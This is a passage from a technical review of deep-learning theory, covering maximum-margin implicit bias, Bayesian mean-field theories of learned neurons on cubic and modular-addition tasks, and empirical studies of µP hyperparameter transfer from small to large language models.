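If the input varies equally in all directions, d_eff equals d. With 1,000 coordinates, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1, the total variance is 1,099. In that case, d_eff is about 11 if the target depends on the high-variance coordinate and 1,099 if it depends on one of the others. The training algorithm needs no information about which coordinate the target depends on.

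This result applies to much more general data than the staircase theorems do. The inputs can be correlated and non-Gaussian, as long as extreme values are rare. The link function can be any function that does not change too steeply.

The drawback is computation, because the guarantee allows the number of neurons and the number of steps to grow like d e^(d_eff), with further constants and logarithms in the exponent. Without those, e^(d_eff) is about 60,000 for d_eff = 11 and about 10^477 for d_eff = 1,099. As in the earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics, this factor comes from the low temperature needed for a good fit, which here is about 1/d_eff. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also cite a lower bound suggesting that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. For link functions with a large generative exponent, a wide class of algorithms needs exponential computation to learn from only about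 d examples.

The infinitely wide network converges in polynomial time when its weights stay on a sphere or a similarly curved surface and the target is itself a network whose neurons point in nearly all directions. The second condition excludes targets with a small, fixed number of relevant directions, so the result does not help with the original problem.

Like the global convergence theorems, this result bounds only the error and does not describe the neurons.

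### Which of many perfect classifiers training selects

The results so far all concern whether a network finds the directions it needs. In classification, a wide network can usually fit the training set in many ways that use different directions, so we also need to explain which of these fits training produces. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, do this for two-layer networks in the mean-field limit.

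Suppose the correct answers y are +1 or −1 and the loss on one example is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its output by a constant greater than one always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and only the relative sizes of the outputs can converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for linear classifiers, these relative sizes converge to those of the classifier with the maximum margin. The margin is the smallest value of y f(x) over the training examples, so it measures how clearly the classifier gets its hardest example right. The convergence is very slow and continues long after the training error reaches zero.

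Multiplying a classifier's output by a constant can increase its margin, so comparing margins requires a measure of the function's size, called a norm. Two norms matter here.

- The **variation norm** writes the function as a sum of neurons whose weight vectors have length one, and adds up the sizes of their coefficients. If there are several ways to write the function, it uses the one with the smallest total.
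- The **kernel norm** fixes a large set of neurons in advance, spread evenly over all directions, and takes the root mean square of their coefficients.

Suppose a function is the average of the contributions of 10,000 fixed neurons, each multiplied by a coefficient. If all the coefficients are one, both their average size and their root mean square are one. If the function is instead a single neuron's contribution, that neuron's coefficient has to be 10,000 to offset the averaging, and the others are zero. The average size is still one, but the root mean square is 100. Concentrating on a few directions therefore doesn't increase the variation norm, which uses the average size, but it greatly increases the kernel norm, which uses the root mean square.

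Chizat and Bach prove that if both layers train in the rich regime, the network ends with the maximum margin in the variation norm. If only the output layer trains, it ends with the maximum margin in the kernel norm.

The difference arises partly because, when both layers train, a neuron's contribution grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If two neurons have growth rates of 1 and 0.8, after 20 units of time the first neuron's contribution is e⁴, or about 55, times as large as the second's. When only the output weights train, contributions grow linearly, and the first is only 1.25 times as large.

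This theorem describes which features training selects, because the maximum-margin solution determines which directions the network uses and how strongly. In Chizat and Bach's experiments with two-dimensional inputs and 1,000 ReLU neurons, training both layers produced class boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer produced smooth curves. In another experiment, where only two of 15 coordinates mattered, training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer, which agrees with their bound for data with hidden low-dimensional structure.

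A network biased toward using few input directions can still learn the wrong ones, because the units of the data can influence which features it learns. Multiplying one input coordinate by ten lets a neuron that uses it reach the same margin with roughly a tenth of the norm.

Lazy training of both layers also leads towards a maximum margin in a kernel norm, here the norm of the neural tangent kernel, because the linearized network is a linear classifier. With logistic loss, this is only temporary. When Chizat and Bach started a network from very large weights, it first approached the maximum-margin classifier for the tangent kernel. As the weights kept growing, it left the lazy regime and moved to the variation-norm solution.

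The theorem has much the same conditions as Chizat and Bach's global convergence theorem: a spread-out initialization, a smooth φ and the unproved assumption that training converges. Here, that assumption concerns only the relative sizes of the neurons. For the ordinary ReLU, they have a partial result under an assumption they call arguably too strong. They give no rate of convergence, even at infinite width. If several solutions have the same maximum margin, the theorem does not determine which one training reaches.

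### Other inputs and deeper networks

Most of these theorems assume inputs with independent coordinates, which images and text do not have. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) relaxes the Gaussian assumption for SGD, including on multi-index targets, but still requires independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one. The Langevin result allows correlated inputs but may require exponential computation.

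For text-like data, *Context Staircase* (2026) describes a similar order of learning with a different measure of difficulty. In networks with small initial weights, the vectors that represent tokens (words or parts of words) first reflect how each token alone relates to the label, then how it does so together with one other token, and so on. If single tokens carry no information about the label, learning makes little progress until the later stages, much as with x_1x_2x_3.

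Depth changes which targets are easy to learn. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) constructs hierarchical targets of Gaussian inputs that deep networks learn from far fewer examples than shallow ones. The first layers reduce the input to a smaller set of features, which leaves an easier problem for the later layers. According to *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), which analyzes an idealized procedure that builds features layer by layer, depth helps only if each layer's representation makes a new, simple signal detectable. Its sequel, *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026), constructs a "deep staircase" in which some useful directions become detectable only through a signal that travels back from later layers, so training each layer separately would miss them.

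It is harder to relax the requirement that the theorist know the target. Calculating a leap requires the list of products that make up the target, and nobody has such a list for natural images or language. The maximum-margin theorem refers only to the training examples and their labels, so it applies without the list. But reading off the features would require solving the maximum-margin problem, and Chizat and Bach know of no convex method that does this directly in high dimensions, so for now the practical way to find the solution is to train the network.

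## Solved cases: modular addition and Bayesian theories of learned neurons

For a few tasks, theorists can calculate the weights of a network's neurons without training it. They do this by describing only where training ends. The calculation assumes that training is noisy and continues until the weights reach a statistical equilibrium.

### Training as sampling

Like its infinite-width version, mean-field Langevin dynamics, Langevin training at finite width settles into a Gibbs distribution. After enough small steps, the probability of finding the network with weights θ is proportional to

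exp(−L(θ)/τ) × exp(−λ|θ|²/(2τ)),

where L is the loss, λ the strength of the weight decay and τ the temperature of the noise.

Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. The first factor is the likelihood, which favours weights that fit the data. The second is the prior, which describes the weights before any data arrive and is here a Gaussian distribution with variance τ/λ. Their product is the posterior. If L is half the sum of the squared errors, τ corresponds to the variance σ² of the noise in the training answers.

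Each trained network is therefore a random sample from the posterior. A theory of the posterior can predict the distribution of a typical neuron's weights, and experimenters can test the prediction by training many networks and plotting a histogram of those weights.

### One neuron and the average of the rest

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculate this distribution for two tasks. In a wide enough network, each neuron responds only to the average output f of all the neurons, so the neurons are independent samples from one distribution p(w). Physicists call −log p(w) the action. Up to a constant, it is

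S(w) = d|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2n) [Σ_j t_j φ(w·x_j)]², with t_j = (y_j − f(x_j))/σ².

Here n is the width and d the input dimension. Under the prior, each incoming weight has variance σ_w²/d and each output weight has variance σ_a²/n. The first term penalizes large weights. The second term favors neurons whose activation correlates with the remaining error. The second term contains a square because the output weight can take either sign, so a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one.

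As in dynamical mean-field theory, the solution has to be self-consistent, because the action determines the distribution of the neurons and hence the errors t_j, which appear in the action.

The first task is a single-index target with a linear and a cubic part:

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z = w*·x and ε = −0.3.

The direction w* has length one, the inputs are Gaussian, and the network has an S-shaped activation function. Rubin and colleagues show that only the overlap r = w·w* matters, and that the action has the form d × s(r), where s does not grow with d.

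The factor d makes the distribution change abruptly. Suppose s has one valley at r = 0 and another near r = 1. If the second valley is higher by 0.1 and d is 150, a neuron is about three million (e^15) times less likely to be at the bottom of the second valley than at the bottom of the first. When the two valleys are level, neurons occupy both. A small change in the data or the noise can therefore produce a new kind of neuron.

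The change depends on a single combination of settings,

u = P²σ_a²/(σ⁴ d n),

where P is the number of training examples. Doubling the data has the same effect on u as halving the noise variance. For ε = −0.3, the theory puts the transition at u ≈ 30.2. It becomes exact when width, input dimension and data all grow together at suitable rates, while the noise and the prior variance of the output weights change so that u stays fixed.

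Rubin and colleagues distinguish three phases as u increases:

- **Gaussian feature learning.** Every neuron is in the valley at r = 0. The weights are still Gaussian, although they can vary more along w* than in other directions.
- **The mixed phase.** Some neurons have moved to valleys near r = 1 and r = −1, while the others remain around zero.
- **Full specialization.** Practically all neurons point along w* or −w*.

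The mixed phase resembles water vapour condensing in a shrinking container. Droplets form gradually because each one relieves some of the pressure that produced it. Similarly, specialized neurons reduce the error that favours specialization, so the valleys stay equally deep as more neurons move across.

### How well the prediction fits

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, with different initial weights and datasets. Their reference networks had 700 neurons, 150 input coordinates and 3,000 training examples. With σ_a² = 8/700, u reaches 30.2 at a noise variance of about 0.18. The trained networks began to learn the cubic part near this variance, and the change became sharper as the networks, inputs and datasets grew together. The measured distribution of r also approached the predicted one, including the probabilities of rare neurons. The agreement was worst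 near the transition, and Rubin and colleagues attribute this to the finite size of the networks.

A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part. The networks learned it from 3,000 because the easier linear part turned some neurons towards w*, and these neurons could then represent the cubic part too. The simple terms of a staircase target help with the harder ones in a similar way. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the required number of examples grows like d instead of d³.

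The theory replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, so it cannot distinguish training error from test error or show the delay between the two in grokking. Rubin and colleagues looked for this delay by training 50 networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples, with a larger cubic part. At a width of 700, the test error fell sharply after a long delay, and the distribution of r had additional peaks that were absent at a width of 2,800.

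The wider networks learned fewer features because Rubin and colleagues kept σ_a² fixed in this experiment. Quadrupling the width then divides u by four.

### Modular addition

The second task is addition modulo M, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. For example, 5 + 4 gives 2 when M = 7. The network receives two numbers b and c and has one output for each possible answer m. The task became a standard example after Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned it and found that the transformer used trigonometry (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

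A two-layer network whose activation function is the square of its input can use a simple version of the same idea. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights form a cosine wave with frequency k in each of the two numbers. On the input (b, c) it computes

(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B),

where A = 2πkb/M and B = 2πkc/M, each possibly with a shift called a phase. The term cos(A + B) depends only on the sum b + c. With suitable phases, the other terms cancel across neurons. The output weights are also waves, and together the neurons give answer m the score

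Σ_k cos(2πk(b + c − m)/M),

where k runs from 1 to M − 1. All the waves peak together when m is the correct answer, so its score is M − 1. Every other answer scores −1. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the answer 2 scores 6 and each of the others scores −1.

A network whose neurons keep their initial distribution can't use this. Rubin and colleagues show that its kernel for a pair of addition problems depends only on how many of the two numbers match. The network therefore treats 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 as completely different problems, although they have the same sum, and needs on the order of M² examples, essentially the whole addition table.

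For the feature-learning network, they use the symmetries of the task to split the action into a separate part for each frequency. If r_k and s_k are the strengths of frequency k in a neuron's weights for the first and second number, this part is

M [½(r_k² + s_k²) − g r_k² s_k²],

plus an additional penalty. The factor g grows as the noise falls and shrinks as the network learns the task. A neuron gains only if it responds to both numbers at the same frequency, because otherwise the product is zero. Without the additional penalty, the reward for large weights would outgrow their cost and the weights would grow forever. Rubin and colleagues chose a penalty on the sixth power of the strengths that keeps the frequencies separate. They report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty, although that calculation relies on a further approximation.

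For M = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the theory predicts the same three phases. As the noise variance falls, the mixed phase begins at about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this range, the error falls by about 30%.

The theory therefore derives the waves instead of assuming them, but it doesn't favour any frequency. When M is prime, multiplying all the numbers by a suitable constant turns any nonzero frequency into any other, so all nonzero frequencies are equally likely.

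### What the modular-addition result establishes

In *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts that began on LessWrong in 2026, Dmitry and Lauren recommend such theories to interpretability researchers and present this result as the theories' main success. They describe it as a complete explanation of the modular-addition network, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision", but the paper supports only part of this description.

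The precise measurements all come from the cubic task. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues trained no networks, and their "numerical simulations" are numerical solutions of their own equations. They say the results are consistent with experiments in Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which used the same kind of network and found cosine-shaped weights.

Dmitry and Lauren also say that the theory predicts the fraction of the data at which the network switches from memorizing to generalizing. But the calculation uses the complete addition table and varies only the noise. Because no problems are held out, only the form of the network's weights can show whether it has memorized the table or learned the rule.

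Their claim that the theory explains what each neuron does is closer to the truth, since the theory gives a full distribution of incoming weights. But it averages over the output weights, so it does not give the relationship between the phases of a neuron's incoming and outgoing waves, which Gromov's solution depends on.

The set-up also differs considerably from that of Nanda and colleagues, who used a transformer and the cross-entropy loss. Rubin and colleagues used a two-layer network, the squared error and the additional penalty. Dmitry and Lauren acknowledge the different loss and add that the mechanisms, which researchers call "clock" and "pizza", differ too. A clock network multiplies the waves for the two numbers, as in the formula for the cosine of a sum. A pizza network adds the waves and then applies a nonlinear function. Dmitry and Lauren consider the two mechanisms closely related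 and say that either kind of network can be modified to use either one.

### When a few neurons do most of the work

Treating neurons as independent samples can also give the wrong answer. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested this approximation on the product of four of 35 coordinates, each +1 or −1. They used Langevin training on networks of 512 ReLU neurons and compared the results with a theory in which each neuron interacts only with the average of the others.

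The basic theory predicted the onset of learning reasonably well. Below a critical number of examples, or above a critical noise level, neither the predicted nor the trained networks aligned with the target. Alignment appeared abruptly in both once the threshold was crossed. A fixed-kernel theory predicted only gradual improvement.

After the onset, the trained networks' test error fell much faster than the theory predicted. Only nine of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the target, which may explain the faster fall. These nine had large weights on the four relevant coordinates. Göring and colleagues propose that neurons with a slightly better initial alignment receive larger updates, which improve their alignment further. As these neurons reduce the error, the others receive a weaker signal, and weight decay keeps their weights small. The basic theory omits this competition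 because it replaces the individual neurons with their average.

Their repair gives the weights on each of the 35 coordinates their own prior variance, whereas the basic theory uses the same variance for all of them. The new theory adjusts each variance until it roughly equals the neurons' average squared weight on that coordinate. If the neurons begin to use a coordinate, its variance grows, the prior penalizes large weights on it less, and the neurons use it more. The variances of irrelevant coordinates shrink. Statisticians call this method automatic relevance determination.

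With this change, the theory closely matched the test error across a range of dataset sizes and noise levels. It also reproduced a region where moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a small initial preference for the relevant coordinates, the critical noise level no longer depends on d. In the basic theory, the critical noise variance is lower by a factor of order √d (√d is about six for d = 35).

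The trained networks had no adjustable variances, so the repair imitates the competition between neurons without deriving it. It also suits this task, where the relevant directions are a few coordinate axes. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that it may work best for such sparse targets, and that it is still an open question whether it works for tasks requiring smooth or distributed representations.

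### Why their infinite-width limit is a kernel method

Göring and colleagues contrast feature learning at finite width with kernel regression at infinite width. Their infinite-width limit divides the output by √n, whereas the mean-field limit uses a different scaling, under which infinitely wide networks learn features. In their theory, "mean field" means that each neuron responds to the average of the others.

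With that scaling, the data change the log-probability of a neuron's incoming weights by only about 1/n. At a width of n = 10,000, the change is about 0.0001, so the weights stay practically at their prior. Training then only fits the output weights of fixed random neurons, which is regression with a fixed kernel.

Rubin and colleagues avoid this outcome by changing the other quantities with the width. For the cubic task, they increase the ratio of the number of examples to the noise variance in proportion to the width, so the data's influence on each neuron does not vanish.

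### Counting specialized neurons

Solving these equations is hard even for small networks. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) replaces them with estimates of how the number of specialized neurons and the required amount of data grow with problem size.

Bayesian theories of learned neurons start from the probability that a random network, drawn from the prior, matches the target. Training data can increase the logarithm of this probability at most in proportion to the number of examples. If the probability is e^(−2000), training therefore needs on the order of 2,000 examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise. The most likely way for a random network to match the target should also show which neurons training produces.

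Take a two-layer network of width n that learns a purely cubic function of one direction, z³ − 3z. Suppose M neurons (M now stands for this number) specialize in that direction. There are two costs:

- Each specialized neuron needs a weight vector of length about one along a particular direction. Since the prior variance of each weight is 1/d, this costs about d per neuron, or Md in total.
- The M neurons have to produce an output of order one, so each needs an output weight of about 1/M. Since the prior variance of these weights is 1/n, this costs about M × n/M² = n/M in total.

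The sum Md + n/M is smallest when M = √(n/d), where it is about 2√(nd). For n = 10,000 and d = 100, this gives 10 specialized neurons and a sum of about 2,000. Without specialization, the corresponding value is about d³, or a million.

In experiments with fixed data and input dimension, the number of specialized neurons grew in proportion to √(n/d) as the network widened. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles their number but halves their share of the layer, so a random sample of fixed size will contain fewer of them on average. This result applies to standard scaling, where the prior variance of the output weights is 1/n.

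The number of specialized neurons also depends on the activation function. For a ReLU network trained on a product of coordinates, the 2025 paper by Rubin and colleagues predicts that this number stays finite as the width grows. This is consistent with the nine neurons that Göring and colleagues found, although they show that count for only one width.

In a network with two hidden layers, width can also affect which layer represents a feature, even when the learned function and the data are the same. With a narrow first layer, the favored solution has some first-layer neurons specialize in the relevant direction, while the second layer represents the cubic function. With a wide first layer, the favored solution leaves the first layer random, and some second-layer neurons represent the direction. If the second layer has 10,000 neurons and d = 100, the estimated switch occurs at a first-layer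 width of roughly 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Experiments showed such a switch as the first layer widened.

These arguments are heuristic. The researchers compare only the patterns they propose, so they can miss a more favorable one. The bound on the number of examples can become useless when the noise is very small or under mean-field scaling, because the network can then fit the training set without matching the target elsewhere. The theory describes networks at equilibrium, which Langevin training can take a long time to reach.

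### Training neurons one at a time

Dmitry and Lauren tested the central assumption of these theories, that each neuron is affected by the others only through their combined output. They first trained a wide two-layer network with two-dimensional inputs and unlimited data. Because each neuron has only two incoming weights, it can be plotted as a point on a plane. After training, the points formed a shape like a four-leaf clover instead of the round cloud that a Gaussian distribution would give.

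They then froze this network and used it as a background for 2,048 new neurons. Each new neuron started from random weights and trained, without interacting with the others, to correct the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover shape, and the network made by combining them had a loss very similar to the original's.

As a control, Dmitry and Lauren repeated the procedure with a background closer to a network that had not learned features. This time, the distribution of the new neurons did not match that of the background, so the match in the first experiment was not automatic.

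The comparison is visual, with no numerical measure of how closely the distributions agree, and two-dimensional inputs are an especially easy case. The experiment also tests only whether the distribution is self-consistent, because the clover shape came from training the first network and the theory did not have to predict it.

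## Experiments on hyperparameter transfer from small to large models

Theories that predict the weights of individual neurons have so far worked only for small networks on artificial tasks. For large language models, the main practical result of the feature-learning limits is a method for choosing hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust. Finding good values normally takes many training runs, and even a second run of a very large model may be too expensive.

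### The procedure

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, proposed searching on a small model instead:

1. Write the large model in µP.
2. Build a narrower version of it, called the proxy, and train the proxy many times with different hyperparameters.
3. Copy the best values to the large model and train it once.

This is called zero-shot transfer because nobody tunes the large model. The learning rate copied from the proxy is a base value, which all layers share at the proxy's width. The µP rules convert it into a separate rate for each type of layer in the large model.

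The method covers the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, the size of the initial weights, and multipliers. It does not cover settings that mainly limit overfitting, such as weight decay, because their best values also depend on the amount of data.

The theoretical argument covers only width. A proxy can save more computation with fewer layers, smaller batches or a shorter training run, but *Tensor Programs V* supports transfer across these only with experiments. In small transformers, transfer generally worked if the proxy was at least about 256 wide and four layers deep and trained for at least 5,000 steps. The best initial weight size did not transfer well across depth.

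### The plot that tests transfer

The standard test plots final loss against learning rate, with one curve for each width. The curves are roughly U-shaped, because training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. Transfer succeeds if all the curves have their lowest point at the same rate. Under µP, wider networks should also do at least as well as narrower ones at any given rate.

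Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, gives the numbers behind such a plot for 24-layer transformers. The table shows the loss on held-out text, with a column for each learning rate (base learning rate for μP) and the best value for each width in bold.

| | 1/1,024 | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, width 128 | 3.84 | 3.76 | **3.71** | 3.88 |
| SP, width 512 | 3.01 | **2.97** | 2.99 | 3.38 |
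| SP, width 2,048 | **2.74** | 2.90 | 7.25 | 7.48 |
| µP, width 128 | 3.85 | 3.74 | **3.70** | 3.88 |
| µP, width 512 | 3.11 | 2.99 | **2.95** | 3.22 |
| µP, width 2,048 | 2.71 | 2.55 | **2.51** | 2.56 |

Under µP, the best learning rate is 1/64 at every width. In the standard parametrization (SP), with one learning rate for all layers, the best rate falls as the network widens. Using the narrowest SP model's best rate to train the widest would give a loss of 7.25, which means training failed.

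A finer search lowered the loss of the widest SP model to 2.57, still above the µP model's 2.51. The SP models also had trainable biases and normalization layers and a different scaling of attention scores, so the parametrization may not be the only reason for this gap.

A plot like this shows only each network's final loss, not which features it learned. The networks at the minima of the three µP curves have very different losses, so they cannot be computing the same function. *Tensor Programs V* presents it as a theoretical puzzle that the best hyperparameters stop changing at a modest width while the function the network learns continues to change.

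### The original tests

Yang, Hu and colleagues first compared two ways of tuning the hyperparameters of a 40-million-parameter translation model with the same computing budget. The budget allowed either five trials on the model itself or 64 trials on a proxy a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations by their overlap with human ones. The median score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. When they copied hyperparameters from a small model without µP, training diverged.

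They then applied the method to two well-known language models, BERT-large and a version of GPT-3.

| | BERT-large | GPT-3 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the proxy | 13 million | 40 million |
| Parameters of the large model | 350 million | 6.7 billion |
| Tuning cost, in full training runs | about 1 | 0.07 |
| Loss with earlier settings | 1.731 | 2.03 |
| Loss with transferred settings | 1.683 | 1.98 |

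For BERT, the search consisted of 256 trials, each using about 1/220 of the compute needed to train BERT-large. The same search supplied the hyperparameters for the smaller BERT-base.

When GPT-3's loss falls by 0.05, the probability it assigns to the correct next token rises by about 5% on (geometric) average. On a range of tasks, the tuned model was comparable to the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. But on one version of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 79.1% for the original 6.7-billion-parameter model.

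The GPT-3 result is weaker evidence for transfer than it looks. The new model encoded the relative positions of words, whereas the retrained baseline encoded absolute positions by mistake. The new model also used 32-bit arithmetic because it had often diverged with the 16-bit arithmetic used for the baseline. Either difference could account for part of the improvement. No one trained the large model at several learning rates, so the experiment shows that the transferred settings were good but not that they were the best.

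### An independent test, and the settings in which it failed

Lingle, an independent researcher, ran the missing sweeps. In his largest experiment, he trained models with 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 190 billion tokens each. Of three base learning rates spaced a factor of four apart, 1/64 was best at every size. A finer sweep showed that the best rate shifted slightly, to 1/32 for the largest model, but training that model at 1/64 raised its loss by only 0.006.

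Most of the smaller tests changed one part of the µP recipe at a time. Transfer still worked with several common activation functions, a different learning-rate schedule, batches four times smaller or larger, and attention heads that share keys and values. In the cases below, the proxy model's best learning rate was not the best for the widest model.

| Change to the recipe | Best base rate, width 128 | Best base rate, width 2,048 | Extra loss at width 2,048 from using the proxy's rate |
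|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable normalization, one factor per neuron | 1/16 | 1/256 | 0.052 |
| Trainable normalization, one factor per layer | 1/16 | 1/64 | 0.017 |
| Usual scaling of attention scores | 1/256 | 1/64 | 0.030 |
| Weight decay, as commonly implemented | 1/256 | 1/64 | 0.033 |
| Lion optimizer instead of Adam | 1/1,024 | 1/256 | 0.008 |

These failures are mild compared with the collapse of the SP model, although 0.05 is as large as the whole improvement reported for GPT-3. Chance or numerical precision may partly explain some of the failures. With Lion, transfer worked again when Lingle averaged the proxy's results over three seeds. With the usual attention scaling, he also had to switch to 32-bit arithmetic. He suggests tuning the proxy without weight decay and adding it for the large model.

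### Other parametrizations transfer too

*Tensor Programs V* argues that µP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. But Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* that SP, µP, the NTK parametrization and the mean-field parametrization all allowed transfer if each layer had its own suitably scaled learning rate. They combined these four parametrizations with three optimizers and trained tens of thousands of transformers, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters.

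The best combination with Adam was an SP network whose input learning rate stays constant while the hidden and output rates fall as 1/n. It outperformed µP, although µP uses the same learning-rate exponents with Adam. The main remaining difference is that SP's initial output weights are larger by a factor of about √n. Lingle also tried µP with SP's initial output weights and found that the best learning rate still transferred, with almost the same loss. In these experiments, giving each layer the right learning rate mattered more than µP's smaller initial output.

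Everett and colleagues' analysis complicates the link between hyperparameter transfer and the feature-learning theorems. Yang and Hu's theorem places the standard parametrization in the kernel regime because it assumes that changes in the last hidden layer align with the initial output weights. If this alignment instead remains weak, as Everett and colleagues assume, all four parametrizations they study have feature-learning limits when each layer trains at its largest stable learning rate.

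Their measurements do not settle the matter. They tracked how strongly each layer's weights aligned with its incoming activations, on a scale where 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment. With Adam, the output layer's alignment peaked above 0.9 in µP but only between 0.7 and 0.8 in SP, and it varied widely during training. The measure combines the initial weights with the changes made in training, so it cannot isolate the alignment in dispute. Haas and colleagues later found that the logits of wide SP networks grow with width, as expected if that alignment is strong.

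Rounding and small constants can also make parametrizations that are equivalent in theory behave differently. Adam divides by the gradient size plus a tiny constant, epsilon, which prevents division by zero. In the mean-field parametrization, the gradients of the hidden weights shrink with width n as n^(-1.5), or by a factor of about two million at n = 16,384. Once the gradients are smaller than epsilon, the updates become too small. After Everett and colleagues corrected this, the equivalent parametrizations performed very similarly.

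Their largest models had more parameters than Lingle's but received much less training. The main experiments used about 6.6 billion tokens at every size, which gave the largest model about 0.25 tokens per parameter, compared with about 19 for Lingle's largest. In other experiments, where the amount of data grew with the model, the best learning rates appeared to fall faster with width.

### Fitting a formula instead

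A training team can also measure the best learning rate for several small models and extrapolate to larger ones, without using µP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an extended version of µP transfer on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks.

For the fitted formula, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters in the standard parametrization at six or seven learning rates each. If N is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the best rate was proportional to

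N^(-0.22) D^(-0.35).

The learning rate should therefore be about 40% lower for a model with ten times as many parameters, and about 55% lower for ten times as much data. The original µP rules contain no adjustment for the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues added one, along with rules for depth, weight decay and mixtures of experts.

They then used each method to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter models had the following accuracies on two collections of four-choice exam questions, where guessing would give 25%.

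| | µP transfer | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 40.6% | 42.8% |

Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, hidden layers, expert routing and output layer. Training the 4-billion-parameter model with these rates gave a final loss within 0.01 of the loss with a single rate. They conclude that training was already balanced across the parts of the network, and suggest that newer architectures are responsible. Their models normalize keys and queries before computing attention scores, and with this step the scores stayed stable in wide SP models. When the researchers calculated the scores without it, the scores grew with width, as µP's developers had warned.

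The study shows that µP is no longer an obvious choice for models of this kind, but it is not a clean test of transfer across width. The larger models were only 1.5 and 2 times as wide as their proxies, whereas Lingle's widest model was 64 times as wide as his proxy. Zhou and colleagues also do not report sweeping the learning rate on the large µP models, so the lower scores of those models could come from a poorly predicted rate, one of the added rules or µP itself. They note that they tested only mixtures of experts and one type of learning-rate schedule.

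### Transfer without stable activations

Some recent language models combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which summarize the text so far in a fixed-size state and so process long texts with less computation. The theory behind µP does not cover some operations in state-space layers, because they fall outside the Tensor Programs framework. Other researchers had derived special µP rules for these layers.

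Seo, Lee and colleagues reported in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (October 2026) that ordinary µP works anyway. They trained seven architectures at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. With ordinary µP, the same base learning rate was best in every case. With the special rules, the best rate changed with width in all six architectures that contained state-space layers, and in SP it changed in all seven.

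They measure success by the transfer gap, the percentage by which the large model's loss rises when it uses the proxy's best learning rate instead of its own. For a design based on Nvidia's Nemotron-H, a production model of this type, the gap was 0.0% with µP and 1.9% with SP. A gap of zero means only that both models did best with the same value among those tested, and the tested values were roughly a factor of three apart in the main comparison. Many of the runs were also short, although the sweeps extended to models with 1.24 billion parameters. Transfer also depended on the optimizer, and it failed with Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, under Muon's recommended scaling.

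The coordinate check, a routine diagnostic, gave the most informative result about feature learning. It involves training networks of several widths for a few steps and measuring the size of their activations, which should not depend on width if µP works as intended. In the hybrid models, activation size depended on width under every scheme that Seo and colleagues tried, including ordinary µP, yet the learning rate still transferred.

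Successful transfer therefore does not prove that activations have the same size at every width, let alone that networks of different widths learn the same features.

### Which developers use µP

Lingle names several language models from 2023 and 2024 whose developers used µP to tune hyperparameters, including Cerebras-GPT, BTLM-3B-8K, MiniCPM and xAI's Grok-1. The Cerebras-GPT family goes up to 13 billion parameters, but its developers used µP only for models of up to 2.7 billion. DeepSeek instead fitted formulas for the learning rate and batch size of its first large language model.

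The evidence for later models is thinner. Zhou and colleagues call µP transfer "widely adopted", but Seo and colleagues say that developers of production hybrid models generally tune each size separately, as with Nemotron-H. The developers of Falcon-H1, a family of hybrids with up to 34 billion parameters, jointly tuned 35 multipliers for learning rates, weight decay and activations. According to Seo and colleagues, the purpose was to stabilize training and improve performance, not to transfer hyperparameters from small models.

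Outsiders mostly do not know what role µP plays in closed commercial models, including the largest ones of 2025 and 2026, because developers rarely publish each layer's initial weight sizes and learning rates. Without those, outsiders cannot tell which infinite-width limit, if any, such a model approximates.

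## Explanations of hyperparameter transfer, and what it is evidence for

If a learning rate tuned on a small µP model is also best for a large one, both models may be close to the same infinite-width limit and may have learned much the same features. Transfer would then be an easy test of whether the theory describes a large model. But this inference depends on why transfer works, and researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which have little to do with features.

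### Why convergence is not enough

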